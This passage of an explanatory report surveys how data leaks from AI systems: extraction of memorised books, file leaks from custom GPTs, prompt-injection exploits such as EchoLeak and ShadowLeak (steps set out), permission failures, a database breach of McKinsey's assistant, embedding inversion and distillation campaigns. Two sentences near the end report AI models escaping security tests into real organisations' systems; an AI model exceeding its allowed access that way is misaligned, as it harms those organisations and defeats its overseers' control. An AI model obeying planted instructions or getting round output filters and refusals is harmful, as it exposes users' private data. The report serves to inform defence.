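That explanation is plausible, but the control covers only one book, and the synthetic stories differ from Woolf's novels both because they were new to the models and because they weren't literary prose by human authors. A control using recent, unpublished novels would separate these two explanations. Whichever is right, a customer can use public-domain books to extract copyrighted ones. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave nearly the same scores as fine-tuning on Murakami, so the choice of author hardly matters.

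#### Who could use this method

The researchers did not deliberately copy passages from the books into the prompts, but they needed the books to write the summaries, which were half as long as the excerpts and followed the original order of events. Someone without the book would struggle to write them, so the method is better suited to an author checking whether a model has memorised a book than to someone trying to steal the text.

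Fine-tuning could also cause unintended leaks. Forty percent of GPT-4o's matching runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the summary described. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. A company that fine-tunes a writing assistant could publish another author's sentences without knowing.

#### Which copy the models learned from

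Liu and colleagues searched for the 50 longest runs from each book in two web collections totalling over 8 trillion tokens, to find out whether the models had learned from the books themselves or from quotations on the web. On average, 61% of the runs were missing. Ignoring punctuation and capitalization lowered this to 26%. Even then, about 13% of the runs longer than 150 words were in neither collection.

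Eighty of the 81 books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another large collection of pirated books. The researchers see this as strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models were trained on complete copies. But the two web collections don't cover the whole web, and most of the long runs were on the web in nearly the same form.

### What the safeguards can do

Training a model to refuse suppresses memorised text more than it removes it. Meta published its largest Llama 3.1 model both before and after training it to follow instructions, so Liu and colleagues could compare the two versions. The version from before this training scored up to 92% on their measure of memorisation, and the later version scored between 10% and 25%. After they fine-tuned the later version on Murakami's writing, its scores rose to between 50% and 80%, which shows that most of the memorised text had survived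 the training.

An output filter checks the answer after the model has written it. Google's filter returned an empty response when Gemini began to reproduce a known text, sometimes with the title of the book. The filter kept running after Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model, and it lowered some of Gemini's scores. Ahmed and colleagues also triggered the filter, but got around it by changing the request and the settings.

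Liu and colleagues argue that Google must keep copies of the books in the system that runs the filter, but a filter could also recognise passages from stored numerical fingerprints. Either way, the provider needs a copy or fingerprint of every text it wants to protect. This is feasible for published novels but much harder for private letters or customer records, because the provider may not know that they are in its training data.

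Refusals are also less effective against an attacker who can retry. GPT-4.1's refusals limited most runs to part of one chapter, but they were inconsistent enough that retrying recovered more text. Grok 3 refused only once in the main experiments, after 23 successful requests for more of *1984*.

### Reproduction in ordinary use

Liu and colleagues also gave their summaries to GPT-4o without fine-tuning it and asked for a passage in the author's style, which is closer to what a customer might request. GPT-4o followed the plot but wrote its own sentences. The average score was 7%, lower than the 11% produced by chance in their control, and no matching run in any of the 81 books was longer than 26 words. In smaller tests, Gemini and DeepSeek behaved the same way.

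The result covers requests for new writing about a given scene. It doesn't measure how often commercial assistants reproduce web pages, code or song lyrics in everyday conversations. A customer who asks for the original text, which takes no special skill, may also get a very different answer. Gemini and Grok, for example, continued a famous novel on request.

Ahmed and colleagues noticed that when the models stopped copying a book's text, they often still imitated the book by continuing with its characters, plot and themes. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened.

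### Why famous books say little about private records

Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between their memorisation scores and the number of ratings a book had on the review site Goodreads. People copy and quote popular books all over the web, whereas a private email or the electronics retailer's support ticket may occur only once in a model's training data. We therefore can't use a success rate for Harry Potter to estimate the risk to such a record.

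These models also date from 2025 or earlier. Providers have since released new ones with different training data and safeguards, so the percentages don't apply to the services on sale in late 2026.

The method of checking results in the 2023 attack on ChatGPT had a similar limitation, although the attack didn't target famous texts. The researchers could confirm a match only if the text was also in their nine terabytes of public data. If ChatGPT had revealed a private record that was never on the web, they would have counted it as a failed attempt. The 10,000 confirmed examples therefore don't show how many private records the model could reveal. An attacker would also struggle to tell real private records from invented ones.

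## Live retrieval systems: researchers' tests and reported incidents

In laboratory tests, researchers extracted documents in bulk from retrieval systems, whether or not the text was well known. Most of these tests left out the logins, filters and monitoring that live products add.

The published tests and incidents on live products involve four ways that data can leak. An outsider can question a public assistant, or plant instructions that an employee's assistant later reads and follows. An assistant can show employees documents they shouldn't have access to. An intruder can also take the corpus or its index through an ordinary software flaw, without querying the model.

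### Questioning a public assistant

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT. The team is different from the one behind the KDD 2026 benchmark. Builders could give a GPT up to 20 files to consult and offer it to the public in OpenAI's store. In March 2024, the researchers picked 25 GPTs in fields such as law, finance and medicine. They assumed no knowledge of the files, so they had each GPT suggest questions about its own subject.

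A plain command to repeat the input had worked on open models, but the GPTs refused it or returned nothing. The researchers then directed the request at the GPTs' built-in document search, and all 25 revealed text from their files. Seventeen did so after one query and the other eight after two, revealing about 750 words per query on average. If the sample was random, as the paper's summary describes it, at least 89% of comparable GPTs were probably vulnerable at the time. An attack counted as successful if it extracted some text, even if it didn't recover a whole file.

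To find out how much of a corpus an attacker could rebuild, they put 100 questions to each of two GPTs:

| Corpus | Size | Recovered with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter novel | 77,000 words | 41.73%, or about 32,000 words |
| Recent Wikipedia articles | 1,569,000 words | 3.22%, or about 50,000 words |

The researchers extracted more text from the larger corpus, even though the percentages make it look safer. At about 500 new words per question, copying the whole collection would take some 3,100 questions, and more if the rate fell.

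The Harry Potter result is the less reliable of the two because the model had probably seen the novel in training, and some of the text may have come from its parameters. The model is much less likely to have memorized the Wikipedia articles, which dated from after 1 November 2023. However, the researchers had uploaded those articles to a GPT of their own. The experiment therefore shows that a commercial product's safeguards failed, but it does not measure how much a stranger could copy from a company's secret archive.

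#### Leaks that bypass the model

A model can also invent a plausible file. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, could check for this because OpenAI's servers sent each user's browser a list of a GPT's files, although the page didn't display it. When the researchers asked GPTs to name their files, the answers were right 84% of the time for GPTs that could run code and 65% of the time for those that couldn't. Some GPTs left out files, and others made them up.

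The hidden messages sent during a conversation contained the full text of 55% of the files in the GPTs tested, so an attacker could read those files without getting the model to repeat anything.

Shen and colleagues also tried to download the original files from 450 GPTs. They succeeded with 284 of the 296 that had Code Interpreter, a tool for running programs, and with none of the 154 that lacked it. OpenAI checked permissions before a download, but users could bypass the check through Code Interpreter. The researchers estimate that this exposed about 80,000 GPTs. These faults were in the web application around the model, so training the model to refuse better wouldn't have fixed them.

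Shen and colleagues reviewed 566 PDF files and found that 163 carried a notice forbidding copying, including commercial textbooks and internal documents from a listed company. Such a leak may therefore harm a publisher who never agreed to the upload. The researchers downloaded the files themselves to demonstrate access, but they don't report thefts by anyone else. OpenAI acknowledged their report.

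Builders could do little about it except switch the tool off. Six GPTs withheld their files because of their builders' instructions, but the hidden messages could still reveal the contents. In a small test of protective instructions, one instruction blocked every download when used alone but none when the researchers combined it with an ordinary description of the GPT's job. Qi and colleagues similarly found that telling an open model not to repeat retrieved text lowered the share of the text they could rebuild only from 88.9% to 87.6%.

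#### What has changed since 2024

These figures describe custom GPTs, which OpenAI is retiring. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, though existing ones still work. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for all custom GPTs. Their replacements, called plugins, also combine instructions, reference files and connected apps. The 2024 success rates can't be assumed to apply to plugins, which would need their own tests.

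OpenAI's guide recommends uploading handbooks and "internal content" for a GPT to use in its answers. A builder who follows that advice wants the GPT to use the text, so it is unclear which of the 25 leaks in the 2024 test the builders would have considered theft.

### Planting text for an employee's assistant to read

An outsider usually can't question a company's internal assistant, because it requires a login. But many such assistants search employees' mailboxes, and anyone can send an email. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented example. Copilot is the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and the security company Aim Security found the flaw. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack, which ran as follows:

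1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business text but contains instructions for the assistant.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about some internal matter. The retriever fetches the email along with the company's own documents, and all of it enters the model's input.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out sensitive details from its input and writes them into the web address of an image.
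4. When the employee's program displays the answer, it tries to load the image. The request carries the address, including the details, to the attacker's server.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Microsoft had a detector for planted instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved sites for images, and Aim Security found a way past each of them.

Restricting retrieval to documents the user may read wouldn't have helped, since the employee was entitled to read everything Copilot fetched. The flaw was that an outsider's text could control where the answer went. The attacker could take only material in the model's input, which depended on the employee's question, so the attack was better suited to stealing a few valuable details than to copying an archive.

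Aim Security reported the flaw, officially numbered CVE-2025-32711, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Three days after publication, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment included in the flaw's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

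*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, but the evidence is a working demonstration, and nobody has identified a victim.

#### Similar flaws in other assistants

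Similar flaws preceded EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a planted email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon fixed a similar weakness in its business assistant by no longer displaying links.

Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had already seen the pattern in a dozen products. He traces it to systems that combine private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. An operator can stop the attack by removing any one of the three, and the ability to send data out is often the easiest to give up. The electronics retailer would have all three if its staff used an assistant that read support tickets and could load web images, because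 any customer can write a ticket.

ShadowLeak, also covered in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email directed the assistant to find sensitive messages, put them in a web address, and visit that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on an employer's network might not have detected it. The researchers reported that the attack worked in every repeated test. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and no victims have been confirmed.

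The same review, published in August 2026, still treats EchoLeak and ShadowLeak as the strongest evidence for this kind of attack. The review describes a confirmed theft from August 2025, in which malicious versions of the software package Nx collected credentials from developers' computers and published them online. The malware also tried to make any AI coding assistants on the machine search for sensitive files. But the thieves didn't need planted text to get in, because their malware was already running on the victims' computers.

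### Documents that permissions should have hidden

Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* explains that Copilot retrieves only what the employee's account is already allowed to open. That is the right design, but it relies on the company setting permissions correctly. In many companies, old folders are open to far more people than anyone intended. This caused little trouble when employees had to know where to look, but an assistant that searches everything they can open removes that obstacle.

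Business Insider reported the result in November 2024. According to Slashdot's summary, *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents*, staff at some customers could read personnel documents and their chief executive's emails. Microsoft responded with new tools and a guide to finding documents that companies had shared too widely. Petri blames permissions that companies had neglected, which is a fair account of the cause, though Microsoft sold the search tool that exposed the material. The report covers access by employees and doesn't establish that anyone took the documents elsewhere.

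Companies can label emails as confidential and set a policy that bars Copilot from processing them, but in early 2026 this Microsoft control failed. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using such emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft attributed this to an error in its code. TechInformed reported that Microsoft's fix had reached most of the affected customers by 20 February. The public notices didn't give the number of organisations or emails affected.

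Microsoft told the news site ITPro that the error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is plausible, because the user had written the emails. The bug broke a rule about what the model may process, not about who may read what. That rule still matters, because an attacker can't use planted instructions to extract an email that never enters the model's input. For several weeks, some companies didn't have this protection even though they had configured it.

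### Taking the corpus through an ordinary software flaw

An intruder who can read the database behind an assistant can take its data without querying the assistant. In February 2026, the security startup CodeWall used an AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that 22 of the system's more than 200 access points required no login. One of them was open to SQL injection, an old type of attack in which the database runs part of a request as a command. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the whole production database. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in AI usage.

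CodeWall counted 3.68 million passages from the retrieval corpus and 46.5 million chat messages that the agent could reach. Extracting that many passages through the assistant, at five per question, would take at least 736,000 questions. None of the defences against extraction would have helped, because filters, similarity thresholds and markers all act on questions and answers, not on direct access to the database. The agent could also have changed the assistant's standing instructions, which were stored in the same database.

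In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed the flaw and said it had fixed it within hours. It also said that, with the help of an outside forensics firm, it had found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else had accessed client data or clients' confidential information.

The two accounts are compatible. CodeWall's totals cover what its agent could have read, and CodeWall says it limited access to the minimum needed to prove the point. McKinsey's denial covers client data but doesn't mention employees' details or the firm's own research, which made up much of the corpus. CodeWall demonstrated access and retrieved some live data, but there is no public evidence that anyone stole the corpus. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic.

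#### Rebuilding text from stolen embeddings

A thief who gets only the index of embeddings, the numbers that represent the passages, can still work out some of the passages' wording. Researchers call this embedding inversion.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues demonstrated the best-known method for recovering text from embeddings. They trained a language model on pairs of texts and embeddings to guess a text from its embedding. The method computes the embedding of the first guess, compares it with the stolen embedding, and revises the guess to bring the two closer, repeating this many times. With one openly available embedding model, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

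Thirty-two tokens are about 24 words, and the passages in a retrieval corpus are often several times as long. Longer texts are much harder to rebuild word for word, because an embedding has the same length however much text it represents. The thief must also be able to compute embeddings with the same model, or a good imitation of it. But a rough reconstruction may still contain a name and a diagnosis, so a company whose index is stolen should assume that the thief can read part of the corpus.

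Many thieves won't need to do this, because operators often keep the passages in the same database as the embeddings. In Lilli's case, CodeWall reported finding the passages themselves.

### What the published cases leave out

Nearly all of these cases became public because the people who found the flaw published it. Researchers seldom write papers about systems they failed to break, and security companies advertise their successes. The academic literature is also skewed towards attacks; Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on live services less than half as often as they test attacks. The published cases therefore can't show what share of products would resist an attack.

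Victims have little reason to publish. McKinsey's statement came two days after CodeWall's. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, gave a much fuller account after OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into its systems in July 2026. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions and found that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets and some search records. Such an account can let readers distinguish what an intruder could reach from what it read, but none of the published cases involving a company's retrieval corpus includes one.

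Victims may also not know that their systems were accessed. A vendor that finds no evidence of misuse can only be as sure as its records allow. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) collects press reports from August 2025 that Copilot could open a file without leaving an entry in the audit log. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and two of the organisations it contacted hadn't noticed.

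Copying data by asking ordinary questions is even harder to notice, because in the logs the questions look like those of interested customers. There would also be no flaw to report and give a vulnerability number. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody does this.

### Which openings a corpus shares with training data

Questions to the assistant and software flaws that expose stored files can leak both training data and the retrieval corpus. The other two of the four ways data can leak, planted text and failed permissions, mainly threaten the corpus.

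| Opening | What it exposes in a retrieval corpus | What it exposes in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to a public assistant | Any passage the retriever can fetch | Only text the model has memorised |
| Planted text | Whatever the employee's assistant can fetch | Normally nothing extra, since the attacker can question the same public model directly |
| Failed permissions | Documents meant for other people | Nothing comparable, since all users query the same parameters |
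| Ordinary software flaw | Stored passages, embeddings or both | The developer's archive, if an intruder can reach it |

An intruder can steal a retrieval corpus or a training archive from storage, as well as a model's weights. The retrieval corpus is more exposed than the training archive because it has to stay connected to a running application, while a developer can disconnect the archive once training is over.

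Planted text could also expose training data if a model has been fine-tuned on private records. If the retailer trained an internal model on its tickets, outsiders couldn't query that model themselves, but an email planted in an employee's inbox could in principle cause it to reproduce tickets it had memorised.

Timing attacks, which the table leaves out, can also expose the corpus. Zhou and colleagues describe how one customer of a shared AI service can infer parts of another customer's prompt from how quickly the service responds. In a retrieval system, that prompt contains the fetched passages.

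A safeguard against one kind of leak may not stop the other, even when both come through the same chat window. For example, a model provider's output filter can't detect the retailer's tickets unless the retailer supplies them. The retailer could run its own filter, but it would still have to decide which sentences from its documents the assistant may repeat.

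## Observed campaigns to copy a model's behaviour

Distillation copies what a model can do by training another model on its answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In 2026, American AI companies accused Chinese rivals of secretly distilling the American companies' models on a very large scale.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. A developer who wants to copy a skill, such as fixing faults in software, would typically go through these steps:

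1. The developer starts with a student that has already learned from general text.
2. A program sends the teacher a large number of prompts that call for the skill and saves the answers.
3. The developer discards answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly formatted.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining prompts and answers.
5. The student practises on new problems, and the training rewards it for good solutions.

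In step 4, the training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make the teacher's answers as probable as possible. For prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $q_\theta$ is the probability that the student would produce the whole answer. Researchers use the same probability to measure memorisation. If the examples are varied enough, the student also gets better at questions that the teacher never answered.

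The formula contains only the student's own parameters and text that a paying customer can collect, so the student can differ from the teacher in size and design. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's training data either, because the answers reflect what the teacher learned from it. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, explains that the result still depends partly on how many answers the developer obtains and how much computing power is available for training.

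The teacher can help with more than step 2. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes four uses for it: writing training examples, supplying reasoning, cleaning other data and grading the student's attempts. Grading matters most for long tasks. Almost any model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after it has been translated into another programming language.

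Distillation is a form of model stealing in which a competitor collects a model's answers to use as a training set. The provider loses exclusive use of its model's behaviour. The answers are usually new text written on request, so a successful campaign needn't reveal any document from the model's own training data.

The most valuable answers include the reasoning trace, which is the working that a model writes before its final answer. The trace lets the student model imitate the steps as well as the result. Many providers therefore hide the trace or show customers a summary.

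### The accusations of February 2026

In January 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reported that he didn't describe the evidence in detail.

More specific accusations followed in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. The Decoder reported that Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models but did not name the company responsible.

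Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account. It reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

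Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That switch is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary customers also move quickly to better models. The links to specific staff would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the records behind them.

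CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1, its best-known reasoning model. But the three companies didn't take equal shares, and DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. If those exchanges were of average length, they contained 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the fine-tuning dataset.

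### From 16 million exchanges to about 190 million

In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave a far higher figure for Alibaba and counts for four other companies. The figures for all five companies total about 190 million exchanges.

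| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
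| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |

The total can't be treated as a rate because the periods differ too much. The June figure for Alibaba also probably overlaps with the September one. Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of the total. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning and used it to train three generations of its Qwen models.

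The totals also include very different kinds of use, so they don't show how many training examples the companies obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. It relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

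Companies can also obtain Claude's answers without sending it requests themselves. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. It also accuses MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company to gather such transcripts. Anthropic's counts would exclude much of this trade, because the original requests came from real users.

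#### Whose data travels with the requests

These campaigns also exposed the data of people who took no part in them. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent it conversations between users and the companies' own models, including names, email addresses, internal documents and working passwords.

This matters for retrieval systems because their prompts include the fetched passages. If the electronics retailer had built its support assistant on a model whose provider relayed requests in this way, customers' tickets would have gone to a company the retailer had never dealt with. No one would have attacked the assistant, and neither a query filter nor a permission check would have prevented the disclosure.

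Resellers also use stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. A thief with the retailer's key could run a distillation campaign at the retailer's expense. The key alone wouldn't give the thief access to the ticket archive, because that is in the retailer's own database.

### The US government's advisory

In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. It names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that these companies have distilled American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

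The advisory adds government backing to the accusations, but it contains at least one mistake. It says that DeepSeek used several American models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, eight months after R1, though DeepSeek may have used it for something later.

The advisory may partly repeat what OpenAI and Anthropic had told officials, since Semafor reports that both companies had pressed the government to act on distillation, but the agencies may also have intelligence of their own. Anthropic's September report covers Xiaomi and SenseTime, which aren't among the six companies the advisory names, and omits StepFun, which is.

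### The campaign to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to obtain model reasoning that the company hides from customers. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing it in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases.

OpenAI first saw activity from the distillation attack in early July. On 24 and 25 July, it observed 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. The 16,000 prompts were attempts, and OpenAI didn't say how many succeeded. They averaged only four per user, so a limit on each account's usage wouldn't have caught the campaign.

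OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether all of it was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to give more details, citing security. Earlier that month, Anthropic had accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of using a similar method against Claude. That makes OpenAI's account more plausible, but both companies compete with Moonshot.

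### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek's researchers answered the 2025 accusation during peer review of their paper on R1, which appeared in *Nature* that September. They told reviewers that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-generated text. Because people post chatbots' answers online, a model can pick up traces of another model's behaviour without a deliberate campaign to copy it.

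The 2026 accusations are hard to assess, mainly because the accusers hold nearly all the evidence. Only the provider can see the accounts, the payments and the full pattern of requests, and it has good reasons not to publish them, including its customers' privacy. It also has an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic, which had supported controls on chip exports for years, argued in its February report that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed. This doesn't make its counts wrong, but outsiders can't check them.

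Others object to the word "theft". Distillation is a standard technique. The Allen Institute for AI used it for the open model OLMo 3, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models. The Chinese companies are accused of distilling models without permission and under false identities, and whether that is unlawful is a separate question. The Decoder noted the irony of Google and OpenAI complaining of data theft, given how developers have gathered their own training data.

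### How much capability the campaigns transferred

The number of exchanges measures how much text a company obtained, but not how much its model learned from it. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers. CNAS acknowledges that outside analysts have neither the original model nor either dataset, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It still considers the evidence strong enough for the government to act.

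Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of programming and science than on abstract puzzles. This could be because programming skill is easier to distil, or because Chinese developers put more effort into skills that customers will pay for. Comparing finished models therefore doesn't settle whether distillation explains the pattern.

CNAS relies partly on indirect evidence. It argues that competitive companies wouldn't invest so much in distillation if it weren't worthwhile, and it cites Chinese researchers who have said that their industry relies on shortcuts. The first point is reasonable, but companies would have reason to invest whether distillation saved them a few months or let them build a model they could not have built otherwise.

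Experiments on public models give some idea of what distillation can do. CNAS reports that the research group Epoch AI found meaningful gains on particular benchmarks. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, reversed the usual direction and trained an American open model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The student improved at financial reasoning, but a model trained on its own outputs reached the same score, so in this case the gain didn't depend on having a stronger teacher. Someone who saw only the student's scores before and after training would probably have credited the teacher.

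The experiment also showed that a student can learn a skill without copying the teacher's other behaviour. On 76 pairs of questions, DeepSeek's model gave much more censored answers about subjects sensitive in China than about comparable ones. Its students' answers were no more censored than those of the original American model. In the terms used for copied classifiers, distillation gave the students accuracy without much fidelity. The result fits the American companies' warning that a student can acquire a dangerous skill without the refusals that limit its use. Yu and colleagues work for a company that builds specialised models. They tested only one field, so the result may not hold for programming or for much larger campaigns.

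#### What the hidden reasoning adds

*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes OpenAI's test of whether hiding a model's reasoning affects how well it can be copied. OpenAI had one of its strongest models carry out programming and defensive security tasks. It then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the stronger model's full reasoning and the other on the summaries that customers see. Both copies then went through a short period of reinforcement learning (described in step 5).

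The table gives their scores on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit known software flaws, and SEC-bench Pro, another security test. The students could use up to about 520,000 reasoning tokens.

| Test and stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
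| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The full reasoning was more useful for training under these conditions. But when OpenAI limited the trained students to about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against 13.6% for the student trained on full reasoning. The second student probably ran out of tokens because it had learned to reason at length.

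The comparison is better controlled than any that outsiders can run on a rival's model, though OpenAI ran it on its own models and had an interest in the result. It measures what the full reasoning adds to a summary, so it can't show how much the students gained from distillation overall. The student trained on summaries still did well after reinforcement learning, which suggests that hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it.

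### Defences and how well they work

#### Protecting the reasoning

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. Separate classifiers (models that sort text into categories) check the request and the answer. GPT-6.2 also ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone changes an earlier message. Anthropic introduced a similar restriction with Claude Fable 5.1.

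OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports large improvements. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) and the Japanese report give the same figures. Attacks on the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

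The attackers in these tests were six AI models that adapted their approach to the replies they received and had only the information available to an outside customer. This is a harder test than replaying a fixed list of known attacks, but OpenAI designed and ran it itself. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two measurements, so their effects can't be separated using these figures.

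If the test rates applied to a real campaign, 16,000 attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier requests would yield about 8,600 traces at the old rate and 32 at the new one. A campaign would be much less useful at the new rate, but an average over many methods can understate the risk from the best one. Anthropic describes a company that tried more than 12,000 different requests on Claude. Most failed, but the company then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

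Anthropic announced its own results on 12 October. According to 日本時事新聞, the company said that new classifiers had cut the amount of reasoning extracted on its platform at least tenfold, and by some measures a hundredfold. It put the rate of wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1%. Measurements on real traffic are more realistic than laboratory tests, but Anthropic can count only the extraction that it recognises. OpenAI's report gives no rate for wrongly blocked requests, so readers can't judge how much its improvement affected ordinary customers.

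The new restriction has drawbacks for developers. Many applications shorten or summarise earlier messages to save money, which can now make the model discard its reasoning and start again. This takes longer, costs more and sometimes gives a worse answer. Anthropic also acknowledged that it charges for requests it blocks.

#### Detecting patterns of use

A single distillation prompt can look harmless. In Anthropic's example, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many real customers also do. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods or take turns sending requests. OpenAI also looks for customers who use its models to score answers or generate large amounts of training text.

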